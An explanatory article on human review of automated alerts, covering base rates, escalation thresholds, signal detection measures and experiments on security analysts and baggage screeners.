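# Human review of automated alerts: how well one person judges them and what written procedures change

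## What the reviewer decides and what an alert is worth

In human review of automated alerts, a person checks a machine's warning before anyone acts on it. An automated system monitors more events than people could check themselves, such as logins, suitcases, radar tracks or chatbot conversations, and raises an alert when one resembles what it was designed to catch. The reviewer judges whether the alert is genuine and either passes it on or closes it. Computer security teams, baggage screeners, alarm-monitoring centres, missile-warning crews and threat-assessment teams work this way, as do AI companies whose staff act on alerts about users and AI systems. The value of the review depends on the reviewer's skill, and at least as much on how rare the event is and how serious each kind of mistake is.

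### One alert, three questions

A common computer security alert is "impossible travel", which means that one account has logged in from two cities too close together in time for anyone to have made the trip. Layman and Roden (2023) built a test from such alerts in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. Their sample alert shows four successful logins from Seattle and eleven from Moscow, 1.75 hours apart. Both connections came through ordinary telecom companies, and the record lists a 0% chance that the user was on a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. Volunteers playing a junior analyst could consult a playbook with typical travel times. They chose "Escalate", which would send the alert to a senior analyst, "Don't escalate" or "I don't know".

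With a single click of this sort, the reviewer answers three questions at once. The first is whether a thief has the password, which is a matter of fact. The second is who should be told (a senior analyst, the account's owner, the police), which depends on who can find out more and who has a right to know. The third is whether to lock the account, watch it or leave it alone, which depends on the harm each choice would cause if the reviewer were wrong about the facts.

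A reviewer can be right to escalate an alert and still prevent no harm if the next person does not act on it. This happened in 2013, when attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts that a newly installed detection tool found the attackers' malware and raised an alarm. Target's security team in Bangalore escalated it to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action, and the theft went ahead. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off.

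Security analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security had happened, from "benign triggers", where the detector had correctly found what it looks for but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. For example, a tool may correctly flag an outdated version of Java that a company keeps to run an old system. Whether that alert counts as genuine depends on whether it is supposed to indicate an outdated program or an attack. Two teams that settle this differently will report different accuracy for the same tool and staff.

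The table below fixes the vocabulary, with the stolen password as the example.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The automated system that raises alerts; a monitor when it watches an AI system or its users | Software that compares the places and times of logins |
| Alert | A notice from the detector that something may need a human decision | "Seattle and Moscow, 1.75 hours apart" |
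| Reviewer | The person who judges whether the alert is genuine | The junior analyst |
| Genuine alert | An alert whose suspected event is real | A thief has the password |
| False alarm | An alert whose suspected event is not real | The owner was using a VPN |
| Escalate | Pass the alert on for action or further inquiry | Send it to the senior analyst |
| Dismiss | Close the alert without action | Mark it as harmless |
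| Base rate | How often the event occurs among all cases the detector examines | Thieves' sessions as a share of all sessions |
| Hit rate | The share of genuine alerts that the reviewer escalates | Of 100 alerts about real thieves, the number sent on |
| False-escalation rate | The share of false alarms that the reviewer escalates | Of 100 alerts about innocent owners, the number sent on |
| False-alarm share | The share of all alerts that are false | Innocent owners as a share of all alerts |
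| Predictive value | The probability that an alert, or an escalated alert, is genuine | The chance that this alert means a thief |
| Escalation threshold | The probability or strength of evidence at which the reviewer must escalate | "Escalate if theft is at least 1% likely" |
| Default | What happens if the reviewer cannot decide in the time allowed | The account stays locked overnight |
| Independent evidence | Evidence whose errors do not share a cause with the detector's errors | The owner's answer to a phone call |
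| Written procedure | A document fixing what the reviewer checks, in what order, and what each finding requires | "Check for a VPN, then call the owner; if nobody answers, escalate" |

### Two meanings of "false alarm rate"

The table omits the term "false alarm rate" because authors use it for two different quantities. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses it for the probability that harmless activity sets off an alarm. Layman and Roden use it for the ratio of false alarms to all alarms, or the false-alarm share. On the same data, one detector can score 0.1% on Axelsson's measure and 99% on the other.

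Specialists mix the two up, so anyone who reads a "false alarm rate" has to check its denominator. Barnes and colleagues (2007), in *False alarms and close calls*, gave a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for American tornado warnings in 2003, meaning that about three warnings in four had no tornado behind them. In a 2009 corrigendum, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?*, they conceded that "ratio" was the correct word and added that 10 of 26 articles in the journals of the American Meteorological Society had used the terms inconsistently with the accepted definitions. They advised authors to state how they calculate the figure. The confusion continues in *StealthCup* (2025), a test of intrusion detectors against live attackers, which computes its "false-positive rate" as a fraction of all alerts. Cazares (2015), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, reserves "false alarm rate" for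 the number of false alarms per hour or per metre of road, and observes that documents in American defence and homeland security use such terms interchangeably.

### What one alert is worth

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, 10 of them dangerous. The detector flags 90% of the dangerous sessions and 0.1% of the rest, so it raises about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are genuine. A reviewer with a hit rate of 85% and a false-escalation rate of 10% then checks every alert. The fractions in the table are averages over many days.

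| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 | 0.001% |
| Alerts | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 | 0.9% |
| Escalated | 7.65 | 100 | 108 | 7.1% |
| Dismissed | 1.35 | 900 | 901 | 0.15% |

When harmless sessions outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to 1, a detector that is right about 90% of dangerous sessions and 99.9% of harmless ones produces alerts of which fewer than one in a hundred is genuine. This happens without any malfunction, because 0.1% of the harmless sessions is still far more than 90% of the dangerous ones. People who overlook this commit the base-rate fallacy, which Axelsson introduces with a medical test. The test is 99% accurate for sick and healthy people alike, and the disease affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

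Axelsson applied the same reasoning to computer security. He imagined a small installation, with a few tens of workstations and one security officer, that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each touching about ten records, would account for 20 of those records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine, a detector that caught all 20 could flag no more than about 1 harmless record in 100,000. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share of genuine alarms would fall only to 58%. If the detector instead flagged 1 harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be genuine, even if it caught every intrusion. He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited far more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

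The same is true in the example of the million sessions. Increasing the detector's detection rate from 90% to 100% would raise the predictive value of an alert from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the share of harmless sessions it flags from 0.1% to 0.01% would instead raise the predictive value to 8.3%.

Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions. He had no measurements of how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, because nobody had then run the experiment in computer security. He relied instead on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested to him that operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. This psychological claim needs its own evidence, but his arithmetic doesn't depend on it. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022) revisited the paper in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. He also emphasised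 false alarms and urged researchers to analyse them as closely as correct detections.

### What review adds and what it loses

In the example, the reviewer raises the predictive value about eightfold, from 0.9% to 7.1%, and reduces the number of alerts that someone else must handle from 1,009 to 108. The reviewer also dismisses 1.35 real cases a day that the detector had caught. The detector itself misses one, so 2.35 of the 10 dangerous sessions get through. Together, the detector and reviewer catch 76.5% of dangerous sessions, which is 85% of the 90% that the detector flags. A reviewer who sees only alerts cannot raise the combined rate above the detector's 90%.

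The assumed reviewer is also fairly good. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, estimates that experienced analysts recognise 85–90% of genuine alerts but reject only 70–80% of false alarms, a false-escalation rate of 20–30%.

A second stage's alarms are more often correct when a larger share of the alerts it receives are real. Cazares gives the invented example of a cargo scanner that examines 10,100 items, 100 of which hold explosives. The scanner flags 90 of the 100 and 500 harmless items, so its alarms have a predictive value of 15%. A more elaborate second system then re-examines only the flagged items and flags 88 of the real threats and 25 of the harmless items. Predictive value rises to 78%, while the share of threats caught falls from 90% to 88%. The improvement comes partly from the quality of the second system and partly from the higher share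 of threats among the items it examines, about one in seven compared with one in a hundred when the cargo arrives. In the example of the million sessions, only one in 112 of the alerts that reach the reviewer is real. For half of the escalated alerts to be real at the same hit rate, the reviewer would have to escalate fewer than 8 of every 1,000 false alarms.

Whether the lost cases count against review depends on what would have happened to the alerts without it. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, modelled a security team that can review only part of its alerts. In the model, the analyst recognises 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. As the share of alerts the analyst reviews grows from 12% to 100%, the probability that a harmless event leads to action drops from 0.126 to 0.007, but the probability that the team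 stops an attack also drops, from 0.971 to 0.885. If 2% of events are attacks, as the paper assumes, the share of alerts leading to action that are real attacks rises from about 14% to about 72%. The authors conclude that full human review is not the best policy for detection.

These figures were calculated from chosen inputs, not measured from analysts' work. The conclusion also depends on the model's default, which treats every unreviewed alert as an attack that the system acts on automatically and successfully. If unreviewed alerts were dismissed instead, the same equations would give a detection probability of about 0.11 with 12% of alerts reviewed and 0.885 with all of them reviewed, and more review would always catch more attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the balance shifts towards human review if the automatic response can fail. A missile-warning crew or a company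 deciding whether to call the police would be unlikely to let a machine act on every unreviewed alert, so the model's main result does not apply to them.

### When to escalate

A predictive value of 7% sounds poor. Whether it justifies escalation depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is genuine, given everything the reviewer knows. If the reviewer escalates, the mistake is a false escalation, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. If the reviewer dismisses, the mistake is a miss, with probability *p*. The expected costs are

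- escalating: (1 − *p*) × C(false escalation)
- dismissing: *p* × C(miss)

Escalating is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second, and rearranging gives the escalation threshold:

*p* > C(false escalation) / (C(false escalation) + C(miss))

The threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false escalation, and 50% if the two are equally bad. Weather forecasters follow the same logic when they warn of fog at an airport far more often than fog arrives. The guide to checking forecasts from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, gives this as a case where deliberate over-warning may be justified.

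With the threshold at 1%, review in the example changes which alerts the organisation should escalate. An unreviewed alert is 0.9% likely to be genuine, just below the threshold, so the rule would have the organisation ignore it. After review, an escalated alert is 7.1% likely to be genuine, which is above the threshold, and a dismissed one is 0.15% likely, which is below it. If a false escalation costs one unit and a miss costs 99, the organisation would lose 1,000 units a day by escalating every alert and 891 by dismissing every alert. With the reviewer it loses about 234, of which 100 come from false escalations and the rest from misses. This saves about 0.65 units per alert compared with dismissing everything, the better of the two policies without review, so a review is worthwhile if it costs less than about two-thirds as much as a false escalation.

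This reviewer's judgements help only when a miss is between about 13 and about 670 times as harmful as a false escalation. Below that range, even the alerts the reviewer escalates do not merit it. Above it, escalating every alert would do less harm than relying on the reviewer, because the dismissed alerts are still too dangerous to drop.

When reviewers have nothing to go on except the alert, every alert has the same probability of being genuine, so the rule gives the same answer each time and a rational operator responds to all alerts or to none. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, call this extreme responding. They contrast it with probability matching, a habit that earlier experiments had found in many people, who respond to about 80% of alarms when told that 80% are correct. Someone who responds to a random 80%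 of such alarms makes the right choice 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), against 80% for someone who responds to all. According to Manzey and colleagues, reviewers can avoid this all-or-none choice by checking alarms against other information before deciding, which takes time from other work but lets them treat different alerts differently. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem for whole organisations, where acting on every signal is expensive when hackers are rare and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

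The hard part of applying the rule is weighing the consequences of errors. A false escalation can take ten minutes of a colleague's day or send armed police to an innocent person's door, and a threshold that suits the first would be reckless for the second. The consequences also depend on volume, since the hundredth false escalation of a day may crowd out a real one. They depend on the action too. An organisation may reasonably ask a colleague for a second look at a probability of 1% but lock an account only at 30%, which is another reason to decide who should be told separately from what should be done.

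### Sensitivity and response criterion

Two reviewers can disagree about an alert because one is better at telling genuine alerts from false alarms, or because one is more willing to escalate. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It treats the reviewer's impression of each alert as a single number, higher when the alert looks worse. The numbers for false alarms form a bell curve, and the numbers for genuine alerts form a second bell curve further to the right. The curves overlap, so some mistakes are unavoidable. The reviewer picks a cut-off and escalates every alert above it.

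Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The response criterion, written *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them: negative for a reviewer who escalates readily, positive for one who wants strong evidence. If both curves have the same width, the two rates determine both numbers. With *z* as the function that turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard bell curve,

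- *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-escalation rate)
- *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-escalation rate)]

For the reviewer in the example, *z*(0.85) is 1.04 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, so *d′* is 2.32 and *c* is 0.12. The next table keeps the sensitivity (*d′*) fixed and varies only the criterion (*c*). It again weights one miss the same as 99 false escalations, and leaves out the session that the detector never flagged.

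| Criterion | Hit rate | False-escalation rate | Escalated per day | Predictive value | Dangerous sessions caught | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 25% | 259 | 3.3% | 85.5% | 295 |
| As assumed | 85% | 10% | 108 | 7.1% | 76.5% | 234 |
| Strict | 50% | 1% | 15 | 31% | 45% | 456 |

All three rows describe a reviewer with the same ability to tell real threats from false alarms. An instruction to be more careful about real threats moves the reviewer up the table, and a complaint about wasted time moves them down. Neither changes that ability. Improving it takes better evidence, better training or more time. A hit rate therefore means little without the false-escalation rate, because anyone can reach 100% by escalating everything. Axelsson makes this point about detectors with a curve that plots one rate against the other for every possible cut-off. The curve runs from the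 corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything, and a straight line between those corners shows how random guessing would perform.

Under the cost rule that Aljumaily and colleagues give for curves of equal width, the best cut-off lies ln(η)/*d′* standard deviations above the midpoint, where η is the number of false alarms times the cost of a false escalation, divided by the number of genuine alerts times the cost of a miss. In the example, η is 1,000/(9 × 99), or 1.12, and the best cut-off is 0.05, close to the reviewer's current one. If a miss were 1,000 times as costly as a false escalation, the best cut-off would be almost a full standard deviation more lenient. The reviewer would then escalate about 98% of genuine alerts and 42% of false alarms, for a daily cost of about 574 units, compared with 1,450 if the cut-off stayed the same and 1,000 if every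 alert were escalated. So a reviewer who adjusts the cut-off is still worth having even when a miss is very costly.

### When the reviewer and the detector err on the same cases

The chain's 76.5% is 90% multiplied by 85%, which is correct only if 85% is the reviewer's hit rate on the dangerous sessions that the detector flags. Organisations often have a number from a training course or a test on a general mix of cases instead, and multiplying by that number assumes that the detector and the reviewer make their mistakes independently.

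Suppose the 85% came from a test on all kinds of dangerous sessions. If the reviewer fails on the same hard cases as the detector, the reviewer would also have missed the sessions that the detector misses, and the chain catches 85%. If they fail on entirely different cases, their misses add up and the chain catches 75%. Multiplying the two catch rates therefore gives a modest error in either direction.

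A reviewer can be wrong much more often about the detector's false alarms than about ordinary harmless sessions. Suppose the reviewer wrongly suspects 10% of ordinary harmless sessions. The detector's thousand false alarms are harmless too, but something about each of them looked like an attack. If the reviewer goes by the same features as the detector, such as a login from an unusual country, the false-escalation rate on these thousand could be 40%, and the predictive value after review would be 1.9% instead of 7.1%. In the extreme case, the reviewer suspects every session that the detector suspects, so the review filters out none of the false alarms and adds only a delay and a signature.

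Adding more checks has the same problem. In *Understanding Protocol Performance*, a study of combining tests into one protocol, Turner (2013) finds that the more the tests correlate, the less each additional one contributes. The model by Aljumaily and colleagues starts with three layers of detectors, before any human review. The first layer catches 61.6% of attacks and all three together catch 95.2%, assuming the layers miss attacks independently. If their misses overlapped as much as possible, the three together would catch only what the best layer catches alone, about 72% on the paper's figures. Aljumaily and colleagues list the assumption as a limitation, since an attacker who can get past one layer may well be equipped to get past the next.

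A reviewer who rereads the data that set off the alert can repeat the detector's mistakes. In the impossible-travel case, a wrong entry in the table that matches internet addresses to cities would give both the software and the analyst the wrong location. The analyst would not find the error by studying the login record, however carefully, but would find it by phoning the account's owner, whose answer does not depend on that table.

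## How accurately one person sorts genuine alerts from false ones

The reviewer in the example of the million sessions had an assumed hit rate of 85% and an assumed false-escalation rate of 10%. People who sort alerts in experiments tend to do worse. In one closely documented computer-security experiment, volunteers judged about three in four alerts correctly, with individual accuracy ranging from no better than chance to almost perfect.

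### An experiment with fifty login alerts

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* is the source of the impossible-travel alert described earlier. In the autumn of 2019, 52 people, most of them students, took part in computer rooms at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. Each worked through five practice alerts with explained answers, then judged 50 more alone, with the playbook in a pop-up window. Two extra items contained only an instruction to press a particular button, to catch anyone who was clicking without reading. Layman and Roden excluded one person who failed this check and analysed the results of the other 51.

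For 25 of these participants, half of the 50 alerts were false alarms. The other 26 saw 43 false alarms and 7 genuine alerts, and this false-alarm share of 86% is closer to what real detectors produce. Participants did not know how reliable the detector was and never learned whether their answers were right. Layman and Roden regard this lack of feedback as typical of security work.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
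|---|---|---|
| Alerts judged correctly, mean | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Alerts judged correctly, lowest and highest person | 0.50–0.92 | 0.48–0.98 |
| Hit rate, mean (median) | 0.78 (0.83) | 0.69 (0.86) |
| Hit rate, lowest and highest person | 0.31–1.00 | 0.29–1.00 |
| Predictive value of escalated alerts, mean (median) | 0.80 (0.80) | 0.42 (0.33) |
| Minutes for the whole task, median | 13.4 | 18.8 |

The two groups answered almost the same share of alerts correctly, but that share is a poor measure of performance when most alerts are false. Someone who dismissed every alert unread would have scored 50% in one group and 86% in the other, and the average participant in the 86% group scored ten percentage points below that. Participants had no sense of the difference. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.84 out of 5 on average and described the workload similarly, although about two-thirds of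 a typical person's escalations in the 86% group were false.

If the reviewer in the million-session example performed like the 50% group, about 2.4% of escalated alerts would be genuine, compared with the 7.1% calculated earlier.

### Why the escalated alerts were worth less

Layman and Roden summarise their main result as "47% lower precision" in the group with more false alarms, where precision means the share of escalated alerts that were genuine. Median precision was 0.80 in the group with fewer false alarms and 0.33 in the group with more, which is 47 percentage points lower, or 59% lower in relative terms. Most of this difference would have occurred even if the two groups had been equally good at the task.

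Take a reviewer with the 50% group's median hit rate of 0.83. To reach a predictive value of 0.80 on 25 genuine alerts and 25 false alarms, this reviewer needs a false-escalation rate of about 0.21:

- genuine alerts escalated: 0.83 × 25 = 20.8
- false alarms escalated: 0.21 × 25 = 5.2
- predictive value: 20.8 / (20.8 + 5.2) = 0.80

The same reviewer then receives 7 genuine alerts and 43 false alarms:

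- genuine alerts escalated: 0.83 × 7 = 5.8
- false alarms escalated: 0.21 × 43 = 9.0
- predictive value: 5.8 / (5.8 + 9.0) = 0.39

The change in the mix of alerts accounts for about 41 of the 47 points. This figure is approximate because it combines medians, and the person with the median hit rate may not be the person with the median predictive value.

The group means support the same conclusion. In the 50% group, a mean hit rate of 0.78 and a mean proportion correct of 0.75 imply a false-escalation rate of about 0.28, compared with about 0.23 in the 86% group. The 86% group saw more false alarms and escalated more of them, about ten each compared with seven, but a slightly smaller proportion. Layman and Roden attribute part of the result to caution, and quote a participant who "escalated many more than that so that a threat would not go unnoticed". Caution may explain that participant's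 decisions, but the 86% group as a whole was no more likely to escalate a false alarm than the 50% group.

In the terms of signal detection theory, the groups had similar sensitivity, with *d′* at roughly 1.4 and 1.2. The criterion was only a little stricter in the 86% group, at about 0.1, compared with −0.1 in the 50% group. False alarms outnumbered genuine alerts by six to one in the 86% group, so for a reviewer who weighed the two kinds of mistake the same way in both groups, the cost rule calls for a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations rather than 0.2. The participants had little information about how rare genuine alerts were, since they had to infer it from the alerts themselves.

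These data are less clear on whether a high false-alarm share also makes people miss genuine alerts. The mean hit rate was nine percentage points lower in the 86% group, but the median was three points higher, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.098). Each person had only seven genuine alerts, so one extra miss lowered that person's hit rate by 14 points.

### Which alerts counted as genuine

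Roden had already analysed these sessions with a different answer key in a master's thesis, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019). Roden counted only two of the 50 alerts in the group with more false alarms as genuine, and therefore described that group's false-alarm share as 96%. The completion times match those in the later paper, so the two analyses evidently cover the same people and answers.

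The thesis's answer key counted two alerts as genuine. On those two, the group shown more false alarms had the better hit rate, 0.98 compared with 0.84, and its 26 members made one mistake between them. Roden concluded that analysts who see a lot of harmless activity learn what normal looks like and quickly notice anything else. But the conclusion depended on two alerts, one of which Roden had designed to be obvious, and the group's advantage disappeared when Layman and Roden rescored the answers, counting seven alerts as genuine.

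The thesis describes 25 alerts written to be genuine and 48 written to be false. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) describes a set of the same size but gives the split as 30 and 43, although the scenarios it lists still add up to 25 and 48. Five alerts were apparently reclassified from false to genuine. If the later analysis kept the thesis's two genuine alerts and added these five, the group means imply that participants escalated the five slightly more than half the time.

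None of the alerts labelled genuine recorded an actual theft. Roden, who worked as a security analyst at the university, took values from real alerts there, added random noise and labelled the results by professional judgement. A score of 75% therefore measures agreement with an experienced analyst's reading of a login record. Experienced people do not always agree with each other. For *SIR-Bench*, the 2026 test of AI agents, five security engineers with three to eight years of experience labelled simulated incidents, with one engineer labelling each case and another reviewing it. They agreed on 94.2% of the decisions about whether an alert was genuine, which is high, but they were preparing reference answers rather than working through a queue of alerts.

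Every participant judged the easiest login alerts correctly, while only 16% of the 86% group were right about the hardest. Even strong participants tended to get some alerts wrong. Four of these involved a traveller whose mobile phone still connected through its home country, which looks like a login from two places at once. The playbook explains this near the end, but Roden and Layman suspect that participants overlooked or forgot the line. Two more involved trips within Europe that were just possible in the time available, and participants probably escalated them to be safe. An organisation whose alerts came mainly from travellers' phones would measure lower accuracy with the same staff and playbook.

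The thesis also gives reason to doubt the finding about time. The 86% group took 40% longer, which Layman and Roden connect with earlier experiments in which people spent more time verifying unreliable alarms. They describe the assignment to groups as random, but according to Roden, a mistake in handing out access codes put all 20 students from one class into the 50% group. Volunteers who came on their own initiative were mostly in the 86% group, and they took 23.6 minutes on average, compared with 16.7 for all participants. Some or all of the difference in time may therefore be due to who was in each group.

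Roden's apparent evidence that experience helps has a similar weakness. The two participants with a background in computer security were correct in 77% of their escalations, against 49% for the novices. But both were in the 50% group, where the average was 75%. Their hit rate of 0.90 and false-escalation rate of 0.28 were almost the same as the novices' 0.89 and 0.30.

### When genuine cases are rare

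People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested for this effect in a simulation of clerical email work. Each participant handled 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, where each participant received three in the whole session. Accuracy fell with the logarithm of the attack rate, so halving the rate from 2% to 1% lowers accuracy about as much as halving it from 20% to 10%.

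Layman and Roden suggest that they found no clear loss of hits because the decline becomes serious only when around 99% of cases are harmless, compared with 86% in their study. The difference between the tasks could matter as much. The email workers had to notice attacks in an ordinary stream of messages while doing something else, whereas the login reviewers had no other work and knew that a detector had already found something odd in every case.

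Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which the more attacks automation stops, the rarer the remaining ones become and the more likely people are to miss them. This applies to filters that remove attacks before anyone sees them. A detector that raises alerts has the opposite effect, because it makes dangerous cases a larger share of what the reviewer sees. Even so, slightly under 1% of the alerts in the million-session example are genuine, and the email workers did worst when attacks made up 1% of their emails.

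The hit rate can fall even when judgement has not worsened, because the cost rule sets a stricter cut-off when genuine alerts become rarer. If ability has declined, the hit rate falls without a matching drop in false escalations.

Training can change ability as well as caution. In an experiment that Layman and Roden summarise, Dutt and colleagues (2012) trained one group on simulated network alerts of which 52% were threats, and another on a set with only 12%. Both groups then judged a new set in which 32% were threats. The group trained on more threats escalated more of the genuine alerts and fewer of the false alarms. A change in caution alone would have moved both rates in the same direction, so this training evidently made people better at telling the two apart. A plausible reason is that they had seen enough real threats to learn what one looks like. This supports training reviewers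 on a much higher proportion of genuine alerts than they will see at work, then telling them how rare such alerts are in the live queue.

### After many false alarms

People may stop responding to a detector that has often been wrong, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Researchers distinguish compliance, acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, taking no precautions when it is silent.

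Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport security screeners on simulated X-ray images of cabin baggage. The screeners had help from an automated explosives detector whose reliability varied. A detector with high sensitivity helped a great deal where screeners performed badly on their own, but automation added little where they performed well. When the detector flagged 20% of harmless bags and only 30% of its alarms were correct, screeners ignored about half of its correct alarms on explosives that were hard to see, the kind they most needed help with.

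The participants were professionals, although the task was simulated, and their results are the clearest warning here about detectors that raise many false alarms. Hügli and colleagues recommend giving operators clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of the alarms are correct. Most intrusion detectors would meet that condition, since Layman and Roden put the typical share of false alarms from these systems above 90%.

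Other people use the probability matching described earlier. Layman and Roden cite experiments by Bliss and others that found it at stated reliabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. This habit becomes dangerous as the predictive value falls. If 1% of alerts are genuine and a reviewer escalates a random 1% of all alerts, 99 of every 100 genuine alerts are not escalated.

When people can check an alarm, many do so instead of ignoring it. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, asked 72 students whether a blurred grid of nine digits contained a 3. The grid appeared for one second, along with a cue from an automated system indicating whether a 3 was present. Students gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 10 for a wrong one. They could give up 2 points to see the grid for another three seconds, which improved their expected score only if it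 raised their chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

Wiczorek and Meyer presented the same task in two ways. Some students believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and others that they were sorting two kinds of tissue with a decision aid. One version of the cue was prone to false alarms, and only 60% of its reports of a target were correct. Students with this cue paid for more second looks than any other group in the cancer version, and for fewer in the tissue version. The unreliable cue thus led students to check more or less depending on what they thought was at stake. Wiczorek and Meyer advise caution about the comparison, partly because students in the tissue version were still looking for a 3, so the two answers were less interchangeable than the labels suggested.

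False alarms can also make people distrust a detector when it reports no threat. In Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler's *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, 60 students searched similar grids after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". When 95% of the red cues were correct, students used the green ones. When 75% of the red cues were correct, they ignored the green ones, even though 90% of the green cues were correct in both conditions. A reviewer who reacts this way to frequent false alarms might spend time searching cases that the detector was right not to flag.

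False alarms do not always produce a cry-wolf effect. Wiczorek and colleagues cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, but compliance dropped only after a larger fall in the share of correct alarms. The login reviewers in the 86% group still had a median hit rate of 0.86, and they could compare every alert with a playbook. The screeners had only a few clues in the image, and they ignored the alarms where those clues were faintest. Reviewers seem most likely to ignore alarms when they cannot easily check whether a particular one is true.

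### Trusting the detector too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without weighing the evidence against it. Layman and Roden's volunteers showed little sign of it. They dismissed about three-quarters of the false alarms, although the detector had flagged every alert as suspicious. Just before the task, however, a message reminded them that a few, many or all of the alerts might be false. There was no comparison group without this message, so its effect is unknown.

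In the experiment with red and green cues, students trusted the machine too little. They worked through two blocks of grids without a cue and two with one, and learned after each answer whether it was right. Wiczorek and colleagues compared the students' sensitivity with that of a person who ignored the grid and repeated the cue.

| Reliability of the cues | *d′* without cues, later block | *d′* with cues, later block | *d′* from repeating the cue |
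|---|---|---|---|
| One colour 90% correct, the other 75% | 1.41 | 1.46 | 1.93 |
| One colour 90% correct, the other 95% | 1.18 | 2.39 | 3.03 |

With the less reliable cues, experienced students did no better than they had without help. Assuming they had no leaning towards either answer, they judged about 77% of the grids correctly, when copying the cue would have got 81% right. The more reliable cues improved their results greatly, to about 88%, but copying would have given 92%. In both cases, the students did worse using the cue and their own observations than they would have with the cue alone, because they gave too much weight to what they thought they had seen.

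Walton College's *Phishing for Billions*, an article about research on scam emails, reports that people underused anti-phishing tools even when researchers had raised the tools' accuracy to 100%. It attributes this to overconfidence and to a wish to understand how the tools produce their results.

Copying the cue worked in the grid experiment because half of the grids contained a target and the cue was right at least four times in five. This would not work for a security analyst, because every item in the queue is an alert. Agreeing with the detector would mean escalating all of them, when perhaps 1% are genuine. The experiment is more relevant to systems that attach their own verdict or score to each alert. If that score is more accurate than the reviewer, letting the reviewer override it freely can make decisions worse than using the score alone. To find out whether it does, an organisation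 has to measure how the score, the reviewer and the two together perform on the same cases.

Whether a reviewer trusts the machine too much or too little probably depends on how well they can do the task alone. Hügli and colleagues found that screeners were more confident where their unaided performance was high. Someone who reads login records every day has grounds for disagreeing with a detector, but a newcomer who cannot interpret them has little basis for dismissing an alert or defending that decision afterwards, and might reasonably follow the machine.

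### Knowledge of the place, pressure and fatigue

Layman and Roden cite an experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) in which people judged alerts from a simulated intrusion detector. General knowledge of computer security helped them detect attacks, but knowledge of the particular network had a larger effect on the accuracy of their decisions.

Analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues gave examples of such knowledge. One team saw a flood of unusual network traffic and asked the networking team at the next desks, who didn't recognise it either. It came from a new security tool that had been installed without an announcement. Another analyst monitored a furniture seller whose catalogue included a "drop table". This is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analyst could not switch the rule off, because a real attack would look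 similar. An expert from another company would recognise the command but, not knowing the catalogue, might well escalate the sale.

Interviewees also described pressures on the cut-off that are unrelated to the evidence. Some security centres monitor other organisations' networks for a fee. An engineer at one of them said of the analysts that "most of them are afraid not to raise [alerts] to the customer". That fear pushes analysts towards a lenient cut-off. Some centres judge their analysts by the number of tickets they close, which encourages quick dismissals.

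Researchers disagree about how much false alarms trouble working analysts. Alahmadi and colleagues first surveyed 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools often report events that did not happen, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming, and four did not. One of the 21 people they later interviewed said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". But Kokulu and colleagues (2019) found that practitioners did not consider false alarms a major problem in their security centres, and Alahmadi and colleagues set out to explain that result.

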